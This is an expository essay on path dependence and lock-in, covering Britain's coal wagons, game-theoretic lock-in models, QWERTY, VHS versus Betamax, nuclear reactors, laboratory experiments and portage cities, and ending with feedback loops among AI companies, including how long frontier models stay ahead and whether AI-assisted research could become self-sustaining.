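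Vested interests differ from the other forces that hold an outcome in place because the people who benefit can respond to a challenger. An established firm can refuse to make its product compatible with a rival's, then cut its prices if the rival finds a way around that. By contrast, learning a new keyboard takes the same effort whatever the challenger does. But beneficiaries don't always have to act. If the law already gives them rights that a reformer must buy out, those rights can be enough to protect the outcome.

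### Britain's coal wagons

The small goods wagons that Veblen mocked illustrate how these forces combine. Collieries and other private firms owned many of the wagons that carried coal on Britain's railways, an arrangement that had suited both collieries and railways in the mid-nineteenth century. The government had also given wagon owners legal rights to protect them from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were too small and generally in poor condition, with antiquated brakes and lubrication, but private ownership and the owners' legal rights remained.

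Scott's *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (2001) examined what the system cost before 1939 and why attempts to modernise it failed. By Scott's estimates, as Puffert reports them, larger modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The investment, including new infrastructure to match the wagons, would have earned a social return of about 24% a year. A *social return* counts the gains and costs to everyone.

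The railways could not capture this return gradually. Tracks and terminals were designed for the small wagons, so a railway that bought a few large ones would still have had to run the old system alongside them. It would have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the wagons, most of which it did not own.

The railways could not freely replace all the wagons at once, because the law required them either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay the owners high compensation. In a hypothetical case, new wagons and sidings cost £100 million and save £24 million a year, a return of 24%. Paying £60 million in compensation as well would raise the outlay to £160 million and cut the return to 15%. The compensation would be a cost to the railways but not to the country as a whole, because the wagon owners would receive it. According to Scott, the compensation rules and the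 small savings from partial replacement together made the investment unprofitable for the railways.

Va Nee L. Van Vleck argued in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain* (1997) that critics who called the wagons inefficient had looked only at the railway and ignored the rest of the journey. Small wagons could take small loads close to the customer, which saved on expensive road delivery and let coal users keep smaller stocks. The whole system could therefore be cheaper even if the railway journey was more expensive. Scott disputed this in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999), presenting evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

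Part of the disagreement concerns what would have changed along with the wagons. Puffert explains that Van Vleck's estimates of the possible savings were smaller largely because they were based on unchanged ownership and regulation. Scott's figures include the gains from putting the wagons under the railways' control, so they are estimates of what reform of the whole system could have achieved, not of profits that a railway manager was foolishly passing up. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law.

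After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons were soon replaced. This gives some support to the view that ownership had been an important obstacle. *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies* (Scott, 2006) describes how ownership also held back technical improvement underground. Many different landowners held the rights to Britain's coal and collected royalties on it, which made it hard for mining companies to concentrate their work in one place and install machinery that could move more coal.

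### How deep a lock-in is

Some settled outcomes would break down after a few people tried something else, while others could survive almost any number of individual departures. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) provides a way to measure this difference. It studies populations in which successful strategies spread but people also occasionally change strategy at random. These changes, called mutations, can come from mistakes, experiments or the arrival of people who don't know the custom. Because mutations keep happening, enough of them will eventually coincide to push the population from one equilibrium to another. The number required measures how deep the lock-in is.

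Two players in a game each choose A or B. They score 2 points each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In each round, everyone in a group plays against the group as a whole. In the next round, each player chooses whichever option would have scored higher against the latest mix, or stays put if there is a tie. If a share q of the group chose B, B scores 3q on average and A scores 2(1 − q), so B is better when q is above 40%. Everyone starts with A, and in every round each player has an independent 5% chance of choosing the other option by mistake.

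In a group of ten, five people must err in the same round before the rest have reason to follow. The chance of at least m errors among N players is the sum of

C(N, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ᴺ⁻ᵏ

over every k from m to N, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of N. For ten players this comes to about 6 in 100,000. The table shows how quickly the chance shrinks in larger groups.

| Players | Errors needed in one round | Chance in any round | Average wait at one round a second |
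|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 hours |
| 20 | 9 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 58 days |
| 50 | 21 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 million years |
| 100 | 41 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁸ years |

Each player makes a mistake about once in twenty rounds, and the mistakes nearly always disappear in the next round because A is still the best reply. The share of players who must err at once to make switching worthwhile barely changes with the size of the group, but a large group almost never strays that far from its average error rate by chance. A hundred players would typically wait hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe to reach an outcome that pays everyone 50% more.

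Lock-in is easier to escape when the alternative is better. If both players got 8 from choosing B together, the group would switch once a little over 20% of its members chose B. In a group of ten, three errors would be enough, which happens about once in 90 rounds. More frequent errors or experiments also help. With 100 players and the original payoffs, doubling the error rate to 10% makes escape about a hundred billion times more likely in any round, though the wait is still far too long to matter.

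The equilibrium that takes more errors to leave will eventually prevail. Once a group of ten is on B, it takes seven errors to bring it back to A, which happens in about 8 rounds out of 100 million. Over a very long period, the group would therefore spend more than 99.8% of its time on B, wherever it started. Mailath and colleagues find that as errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in what they call the *long-run equilibrium*.

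In two-option games like this one, that equilibrium is the *risk-dominant* one, the choice that does better against someone equally likely to pick either option. It may not be the one that pays best. If A instead pays 2 whatever the other player does, while B still pays 3 only if both choose it, B is worth choosing only when more than two thirds of the group is on it. It takes seven errors to move ten players off A but only four to move them off B, so they end up spending nearly all their time on A, which is safer, although they would earn more on B.

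The result also depends on people making errors equally often in both outcomes. Suppose that in the first game players make errors only 1% of the time when A is the custom, perhaps because everyone knows it well, but 20% of the time when B is. Ten players would then leave B far more often than A, even though leaving B takes more errors. A custom can therefore outlast a better one if people experiment less under it.

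These waiting times assume that everybody meets everybody. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares this arrangement with one in which people deal only with a few neighbours. For example, the 100 players of the first game could be arranged in a ring, with each playing only with the two people beside them. A player with one neighbour on A and one on B would earn 2 by choosing A and 3 by choosing B, so one neighbour on B is enough to make B the better choice. If two adjacent players choose B by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to stay with it. The players on either side of the pair now also have a neighbour on B, so they switch in the next round.

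At a 5% error rate, some neighbouring pair among the 100 makes this double mistake in about one round in five. The group on B then gains a person at each end every round, and the whole ring is on B within about 50 rounds. If the same 100 people had all played against each other, with the same payoffs and error rate, they would have stayed on A practically for ever. Ellison concludes that history largely determines what people do in large populations with uniform matching, but that the forces favouring the risk-dominant equilibrium may have time to work when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

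Local contact shortens the wait only when the alternative can spread from a small group. In the game where A is safe, a player with one neighbour on each option earns 4 from A and 3 from B. Two neighbours who choose B by mistake will therefore go back to A, and the old outcome is as secure in the ring as it was in the larger group. Farmers can face a similar problem. Some would like to control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but pesticide drifting from nearby fields can make this impossible. Cowan and Gunby, whose work Puffert describes, found that the insects are practical only if all the farms close to one another use them. When many farms are involved, the difficulty of persuading every farmer often prevents the change.

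The very large figures in the table also depend on each person's mistakes being independent of everyone else's. That assumption suits forgetful drivers better than firms that read the same news or customers who see the same advertisement. If a warning about A led 41 of the 100 players to try B in the same round, the group would move to B straight away, without waiting for 41 independent mistakes to coincide. A committed minority who chose B whatever the others did would also reduce the number of mistakes needed. The depth of a lock-in therefore measures how well it withstands people acting separately, and we can infer very little from it about what would happen if they acted together.

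## Whether markets lock in to inferior outcomes

Economists disagree about how often markets settle on the worse of two options. David and Arthur argued in the 1980s that this could easily happen, and their best-known example was the typewriter keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they could find almost no evidence that the standard keyboard was inferior. They have since challenged the theory and other cases as well.

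### Arthur's second table

In Arthur's two-type model, some people prefer A and others prefer B, so whichever technology wins, some adopters are pleased. To show that a market could settle on the worse technology for everyone, Arthur's 1989 article added a second table of payoffs, which Puffert reproduces, in which all adopters are alike. Adopting A yields 10 plus 0.1 for each previous adopter of A, and adopting B yields 4 plus 0.3 for each previous adopter of B. As before, nobody owns either technology, each person chooses once, and their payoff stays the same afterwards.

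The first person can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, the third 10.2 with 4, and so on, so everyone takes A. The table below compares that market with one in which everyone takes B.

| People who have adopted | Next payoff, all on A | Next payoff, all on B | Total so far, all on A | Total so far, all on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 343.5 | 250.5 |
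| 50 | 15 | 19 | 622.5 | 567.5 |
| 61 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

After 30 adoptions, B becomes the better technology for the next person. It takes longer to become better overall, because the first 30 people would have done worse with B and nothing later makes up their loss. For N adopters, the totals are

A: 10N + 0.05N(N − 1)

B: 4N + 0.15N(N − 1)

and they are equal when 6N = 0.1N(N − 1), which gives N = 61, or 60 if we treat adoption as a continuous flow. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, put this crossing point at 50, where A is in fact still 55 ahead. If payoffs rise only after every tenth adopter, as they assume in a footnote, the crossing comes at 70. The slip does not affect either side's case. With 100 adopters, people who each made the best choice available end up 390 short of what they could have had.

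Because the adopters are identical, chance plays no part in this result. The example therefore shows lock-in to an inferior technology without path dependence, as Arthur acknowledged. He had already noted in 1983 that a market of identical adopters can easily become inefficient if the two technologies improve at different rates.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that economists were using one term for three claims of very different strength:

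- *First-degree path dependence.* An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
- *Second-degree path dependence.* A choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it and find it expensive to change.
- *Third-degree path dependence.* People knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative would bring benefits greater than its costs, and they still did not get it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome *remediable*, a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson.

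Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with the standard economic account of markets. Every economy inherits buildings, laws and skills, so lasting effects are everywhere, and people with limited knowledge will always make some choices they later regret. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence establish one of these weaker claims and then treat the strong one as proved.

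The cost of organising a better outcome counts in this test. If persuading the hundred adopters to take B would cost 500, that exceeds the gain of 390, so the market outcome is not an error that anyone could profitably correct.

### The owner who pays people to start

Liebowitz and Margolis think that remediable mistakes should be rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by preventing it. Suppose a company owns B and knows all the payoffs. A is worth 10 while nobody has adopted it, so the company has to pay the first adopter 6 to choose B, the second 5.70, and so on down to 0.30 for the twentieth, a total of 63. After that, B is worth at least 10 without a subsidy, and the company can start to charge for it. The hundredth adopter would pay up to 23.70, and the last 80 adopters together would pay up to 948.

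If A also has an owner, that owner can offer subsidies, but B creates more value, so its owner can bid more. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 and B's owner up to 2,090. For B, they counted eleven groups of ten adopters instead of ten groups. The correct figure is 1,750, which is still enough to outbid A's owner.

Liebowitz and Margolis use the market for land as their model. Firms often benefit from having other firms nearby, so nobody wants to move to an empty site first. A landowner can offer the first arrivals low rents and recover the money from those who come later. Patents and copyrights can let a technology's owner do the same. Liebowitz and Margolis add that when payoffs rise with every adopter, sensible people would rather wait, so someone has to reward early adopters before any technology can spread. This problem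 does not arise in Arthur's model because its adopters cannot wait.

A shared standard is different because its payoffs depend on how many people eventually use it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if a hundred people all know the payoffs in the table, they will foresee that B is better and choose it. Everyone choosing B is one equilibrium, but everyone choosing A is another, because someone who expects the other 99 to choose A would get 19.90 from A and only 4 from B. To settle on B, people must not only know the payoffs but also trust one another to act on them, and an owner's promotion may create that trust.

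### When nobody knows which option is better

An owner who does not know how much B will improve has no reason to spend 63 on it. Puffert replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that this uncertainty is usual in the cases David and Arthur cite. New technologies are unproven, and A may attract everyone simply because suppliers and buyers expect it to stay ahead. David had argued in 1987 that lock-in is sometimes interesting because it can happen before anyone knows the payoffs.

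In Arthur's example, a market may have little time to switch to the better technology. Suppose 20 of the hundred people have taken A when somebody discovers how good B could become. If the other 80 all choose B, they will receive 1,268 in total, compared with 1,276 if they continue with A. Even a perfectly organised group would therefore stay with A, although the whole market would have been 26% better off if everyone had chosen B from the start. The first 20 could not have learned this from their experience with A. Liebowitz and Margolis would class this as second-degree path dependence, and they would be right that there is no longer anything to remedy, but the loss is as large as it would have been if everybody had known B's potential from the start.

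David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, also criticized the argument that markets correct their own mistakes. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why, if a better keyboard existed, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not already found it profitable to install one. David considered this circular because it assumes that someone would already have corrected any market failure large enough to matter. A switch that would benefit everyone may also be unprofitable for a single firm. The insurance company would have to retrain each new typist it hired, and it would lose that investment whenever one left for another employer.

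David and his critics also disagree about who has to prove what. David argues that once a market has network effects, the theorems that lead economists to expect an efficient result no longer apply, so anyone who claims that the outcome is the best available should have to show it. McCloskey wanted evidence that the losses were large. David had cited the roughly $300 billion he expected the world to spend on the millennium bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. McCloskey thought this was small compared with what India could gain from better schooling and other reforms. David also objects to measuring the loss only by comparing today's options, because people may have spent heavily over the years adapting to a poor choice, and those costs count even if the adaptations now work well.

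The test of Liebowitz and Margolis seems right for a government deciding whether to intervene, since correcting a mistake makes no sense when the cost exceeds the benefit. It is too narrow for a historian who wants to know whether people could have ended up better off. Puffert adds that path dependence can decide which firm profits from a standard even when the rival standards are equally good, which the three degrees do not cover. His strongest candidate for a remediable loss is Britain's coal wagons, but there too nobody has shown that legal reform would have been worth its cost.

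### The QWERTY keyboard

David traces the standard keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors were already building typewriters without typebars. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row contained DHIATENSOR, enough letters to spell more than 70% of English words.

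According to David, QWERTY won because of how people learned to type. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and from the start its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and people who wanted office jobs had a reason to learn the layout that most offices had. Employers seldom paid for training, because typists could take the skill elsewhere. Manufacturers could change the letters on their machines cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

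The claim that adopting QWERTY was a costly mistake rests mainly on comparisons with a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that typists who retrained on this keyboard worked so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and found serious faults in it. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001), a review largely sympathetic to them, describes these faults. The Navy's researchers had left out part of the data on typists who retrained on QWERTY. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies at the time and may well have taken part in the trials. His own earlier comparisons had used students of different ages and abilities, with no control group.

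In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, which manages the US government's offices and supplies, and concluded that retraining typists on Dvorak would never repay its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis think this study has flaws too. They also cite ergonomics research that, according to Puffert, puts Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, estimates it at about 10%.

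Even a 10% gain in typing speed may not justify switching keyboard layouts. Suppose a typist spends four hours a day at the keyboard and would need 100 hours to learn Dvorak. If Dvorak were 5% faster, it would save about 11 minutes a day, and the typist would need 525 working days to recover the time spent training. If it were 10% faster, this would take 275 working days. Someone learning to type for the first time has no old skill to replace, and would benefit at once if Dvorak keyboards were as easy to find as QWERTY ones. Typists can therefore be worse off than if Dvorak had become the standard, even when those already trained on QWERTY would gain too little from switching now.

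The evidence on how QWERTY first won is less complete. Liebowitz and Margolis found that typists using other keyboards had won some of the early speed contests, which weakens the popular story that QWERTY won because of one famous contest. Puffert points out that David's argument was about typing schools. For David, the contest mattered mainly because it showed that touch typing worked, when people could learn it only on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists for their customers. Neither side has established how much training manufacturers gave. David's account of the mechanism remains plausible, but the keyboard is poor evidence that markets settle on much worse technologies.

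### VHS and Betamax

In a 1990 article, Arthur used home video recorders to illustrate how a small lead might grow. Shops would stock more films for the system with more users, and new buyers would choose the system with more films. He added that if Sony's Betamax was better than its rival VHS, as many people believed, the market had not produced the best outcome.

The history that Liebowitz and Margolis assembled gives little support to the belief that VHS was the inferior format. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with paperback-sized cassettes that recorded for one hour. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape. Slowing the tape lengthens a recording but worsens the picture, so VHS could offer a longer recording at the same quality, or a better picture for the same length. When Sony doubled its recording time to two hours, VHS went to four, and when Betamax later reached five, VHS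 reached eight. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, found the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once, and no difference once.

Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling it within months of arriving in the summer of 1977. By mid-1979 VHS led by more than two to one in the United States, and in 1983 Betamax's share of world sales was 12%. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that buyers could recognise a better product and overturn an early lead.

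Positive feedback did play a part, although not quite as Arthur suggested. Puffert describes a 1992 study in which Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that film rental became important only after VHS had a strong lead. Rental helps explain why Sony eventually gave up Betamax instead of keeping a small market share. Before that, the feedback worked through manufacturers and distributors, who backed VHS because they saw others backing it and expected it to win. JVC, the company behind VHS, shared the system with several large competitors, and together they quickly built factories, while Sony had no major partner at the start.

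The effect of playing time on the result is harder to determine. Early Betamax cassettes could not hold an American football game, but later ones could. Puffert suggests that this temporary weakness may have had permanent effects because companies were still choosing a format. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a lasting advantage, since it always allowed a better picture for a given recording time. On either account, buyers did not end up with a clearly worse machine.

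Both systems also had wealthy owners, and shoppers could easily compare a one-hour tape with a two-hour one. These conditions favour Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Liebowitz and Margolis later offered similar evidence from computer software, where they found that better products readily won markets. Such cases cannot show what happens when nobody owns the better option or when its quality appears only after years of development.

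### Nuclear reactors

The quality of a reactor design is much harder to judge in advance. Most civilian reactors use ordinary, or "light", water to carry heat away from the fuel. In a 1990 study that Puffert summarises, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant because of the Cold War. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and for political reasons the United States cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. The experience engineers then gained with light water made it the sensible choice for the next plant. Cowan saw good scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better with the same amount of development.

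Cowan set out a general form of the problem in a 1991 model. Each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is, but the person who makes the trial receives little of the benefit. Suppose that A is certain to be worth 10, while B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, and nobody will know which until someone tries it. B is worth 9 on average, so each buyer in turn chooses A. If one of a hundred buyers tried B, that buyer would expect to lose 1, but the other 99 would have a 50% chance of gaining 4 each, for a total expected gain of 198. A planner acting for all hundred would fund the trial, and so might an owner of B who could charge the later users.

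Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a market of this kind could fail in a way that a planner could, in principle, correct, but they are sceptical of claims about what an undeveloped technology would have become. They argue that nobody can test whether electric cars would have overtaken petrol cars if manufacturers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries, because the knowledge that work would have produced does not exist. David flatly calls light water an inferior reactor technology, but Cowan's argument cannot establish this, because the same difficulty applies.

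The reactor case is also weak evidence about markets, because governments paid for the early work and had political reasons for their choice. But it shows how learning can preserve a decision after the reasons for it have disappeared. It also suggests that a powerful sponsor may speed up lock-in if its aims differ from those of the eventual users.

### Platforms in the laboratory

In historical cases, nobody knows for certain how good the losing option would have been. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs themselves. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of which was better by design, and sometimes gave the inferior platform a head start. Their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), reports that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in any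 of the sixty markets they ran.

If the sixty markets were independent, finding no failures among them would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 5% under the same conditions. The result is much weaker evidence about other conditions. Participants could choose again in the next round, whereas Arthur's adopters had to keep what they chose. Participants could also compare fixed payoffs, so the experiment removed the ignorance that Puffert considers central to the historical cases. Bozzo (2009), writing on an economics blog, objected that the experiment did not have increasing returns in David's sense, because in Arthur's model a technology's payoff rises with the total number of past adoptions.

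The result also depended on details of the payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first repeated the experiment and found, as Hossain and Morgan had, that markets moved almost perfectly to the better platform, even after the inferior one had begun as a monopoly. They then raised some of the payoffs that people received when they failed to coordinate. This left everyone's best replies, the risk-dominant platform and the minimum payoff a player could guarantee unchanged, so standard theories gave no reason to expect a different outcome. But markets no longer moved reliably to the better platform. In a later version of the paper, they report that an initial monopoly for the inferior platform also made the results less efficient, and that people seemed to be learning from experience instead of reasoning their way to the best equilibrium.

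In another experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) again found that markets always tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. Together, the experiments give good reason to doubt that a head start is enough to trap people who can see a better option and move to it freely. They give much less reason to be confident that large markets will avoid lock-in, because escape by chance is far less likely there.

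### Cities that outlived their rapids

*Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), by the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin, tests for path dependence on a much larger scale, in the geography of where people live. It studies places in the United States where rapids once forced river traders to unload their boats and carry goods overland. Many of these places lie on the fall line, where rivers in the south-east drop towards the coastal plain. The stops attracted trade, and some of the falls also powered early factories. Railways and other sources of power made both advantages obsolete long ago, but Bleakley and Lin found that people still cluster at the old portage sites.

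This design is strong because geology, rather than settlers' judgement, determined where the rapids were. Researchers can also compare a portage site with other points along the same river or fall line. This makes it less likely that the cities survive only because their founders chose unusually good land, although a site could still have some other lasting advantage. Old buildings and roads can keep people in place for a while, but if they were the only reason to stay, the cities should have shrunk towards the size of their neighbours by now, as those assets wore out. Continued clustering fits better with increasing returns, where firms and workers come because others are already there.

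The survival of cities beside waterfalls that are no longer useful is good evidence of path dependence, on a scale no laboratory could match, but it does not show whether anyone is worse off. A city may be just as productive there as it would have been thirty miles away, in which case its location is a first-degree outcome, like the side of the road a country drives on. To measure a loss, researchers would have to estimate how the same region would have done with its cities elsewhere, including the cost of everything people built to suit the current locations.

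## Feedback loops among AI companies and platforms

The company with the best AI model tends to attract the most users. Their conversations can help it train a better model, their payments can buy more chips, and the model can help the company's engineers build the next one. If these loops are strong enough, whichever company gets ahead first could stay ahead, as a technology does in Arthur's queue once its lead passes the tipping point. Economists studied keyboards and reactors long after those markets had settled, but the AI market is still changing, so we can look at what has happened to leads so far.

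### When a lead grows

Suppose one company leads its nearest rival in model quality, users or revenue. In each round of competition, the lead grows by a fraction *a* because the leader has more data or money. Rivals copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy the same chips, which reduces the lead by a fraction *b*. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by 1 + *a* − *b*.

With feedback of a = 0.10 and copying of b = 0.15, a lead of 100 points shrinks to 95 after one round and halves in about 14 rounds. With the values swapped, it grows to 105 after one round and doubles in about 14. The leader benefits from positive feedback in both cases, but the lead lasts only if the feedback is stronger than the copying, so showing that a loop exists is not enough to show that a lead will last.

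Early on, imprecise measurements could hide the difference between the two cases. After four rounds, the lead is 81 in the first and 122 in the second. A company in the first case could make its lead grow in two ways. It could raise a to 0.20 by learning more from its users, or cut b to 0.05 by making itself harder to copy. Either change turns a 5% loss per round into a 5% gain, but only learning more from users gives customers a better product.

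### How long models stay in front

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

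The count includes every change in the leading model, even when a company replaces its own. Epoch AI's published scores give this sequence of leaders over one winter and spring.

| Leading model | Company | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 155.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 156.6 |
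| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 |

Two of the five changes only moved the lead from one OpenAI model to another. The margins were also small. GPT-5.2 Pro scored less than a point above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide, so some of the changes may be noise. But if leads had been compounding since 2023, we would expect a clear gap by now.

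In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the index. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic had not led it since launching Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. If the market had already tipped, a company that had been behind for two years would not have regained the lead. But all the recent leaders are rich, well-established laboratories, so these changes are weak evidence of whether a newcomer could do the same.

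Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are cheaper and which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag looks longer when measured in points than in months.

The lead has been much steadier between countries. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Staff, money and chips may move more easily between American laboratories than between the United States and China, which would make b smaller between the two countries.

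### What users teach a model

An AI company can learn from which answers its users accept, correct or abandon, and use what it learns to train its next model. One limit on this feedback loop is that each extra piece of data usually adds less information than the one before. Suppose two companies want to know what share of people prefer one style of answer to another, and the leader has four times as many users as its rival. If opinion is evenly divided, the rival's sample of 100 ratings gives a typical error of 5 percentage points, and the leader's sample of 400 gives 2.5. Once both companies have a hundred times as many ratings, the errors are 0.5 and 0.25 points, so the leader's advantage shrinks from 2.5 points to a quarter of a point.

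Additional data on unusual or difficult tasks loses its value much more slowly, because even the largest company sees few examples. One long programming job, whether it succeeded or failed, may improve a model more than thousands of ordinary questions. The company that leads in such tasks could therefore keep its advantage for longer.

Rivals can also get data without users. They can pay specialists to write and grade answers, or train on answers from the leader's model. The second method is called *distillation*, and the leader's terms of service usually forbid it. And many business customers do not let an AI company train on their data.

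It is unclear how large *a* is for this loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine economists and AI researchers looked for the figures needed to model AI progress and found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. They also cite one view that most improvements in training methods are really improvements in data, and an opposite view that better methods mainly let a model learn more from the data it has. Neither view distinguishes users' conversations from data that a rival could buy.

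### Revenue, investors and chips

Companies with more revenue can buy more computing power, or *compute*, and models trained with more compute are generally better. Comparing models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that Epoch's index rises by 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling training compute therefore goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, slightly less than the frontier gained between November 2025 and April 2026.

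On this estimate, a company that always has twice its rival's training compute would stay 4.5 points ahead, other things being equal. A 9-point lead would require four times the rival's compute, and a 13.5-point lead eight times. The revenue loop can keep widening a lead in capability only if the leader's spending keeps growing faster than its rival's. The estimate is rough, because models trained with more compute tend to differ in other ways too.

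Outside investment can greatly weaken the feedback loop. If the leader can spend $20 billion from sales and its rival $10 billion, investors who expect the rival to catch up can provide the other $10 billion. Cunningham and colleagues say that investors largely finance the laboratories' budgets based on expectations about the future, not current revenue. A company can therefore keep competing without being the leader. But expectations could also turn against the company in second place, as they can in Katz and Shapiro's model, and investors would then withdraw money just when it fell behind.

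OpenAI's long head start with ChatGPT has not kept it clearly ahead in revenue. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. In mid-August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Six weeks later, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. The companies may count revenue differently, so it is hard to say which is ahead now. Cunningham and colleagues put normal growth at about threefold a year and call Anthropic an exception.

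These figures show that a follower can gain a great deal of business quickly, but they do not show that many customers have switched. Farrell and Klemperer's work on switching costs suggests that the follower may mostly have won new customers.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more of Anthropic's figures. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. All three figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and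 lines of code are a poor measure of research.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Much of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using the model for weeks before any competitor could try it, which gives the feedback loop time to operate before competitors can start copying.

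Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more staff or compute. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three numbers:

- *The return to research*, which is how fast training methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
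- *The effect of better models on research*, which is how much more effective research becomes with each extra point on Epoch's index. This is the least certain of the three.
- *The effect of better methods on models*. Better methods let a laboratory get the same result from less compute, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that they raise the index as much as extra compute would, and again use 6.5.

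For the product to exceed 1, the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would therefore have to make research more than about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. If the engineers had gained nothing from Sonnet, a fourfold gain would work out to 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself,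 though it seems to be getting stronger.

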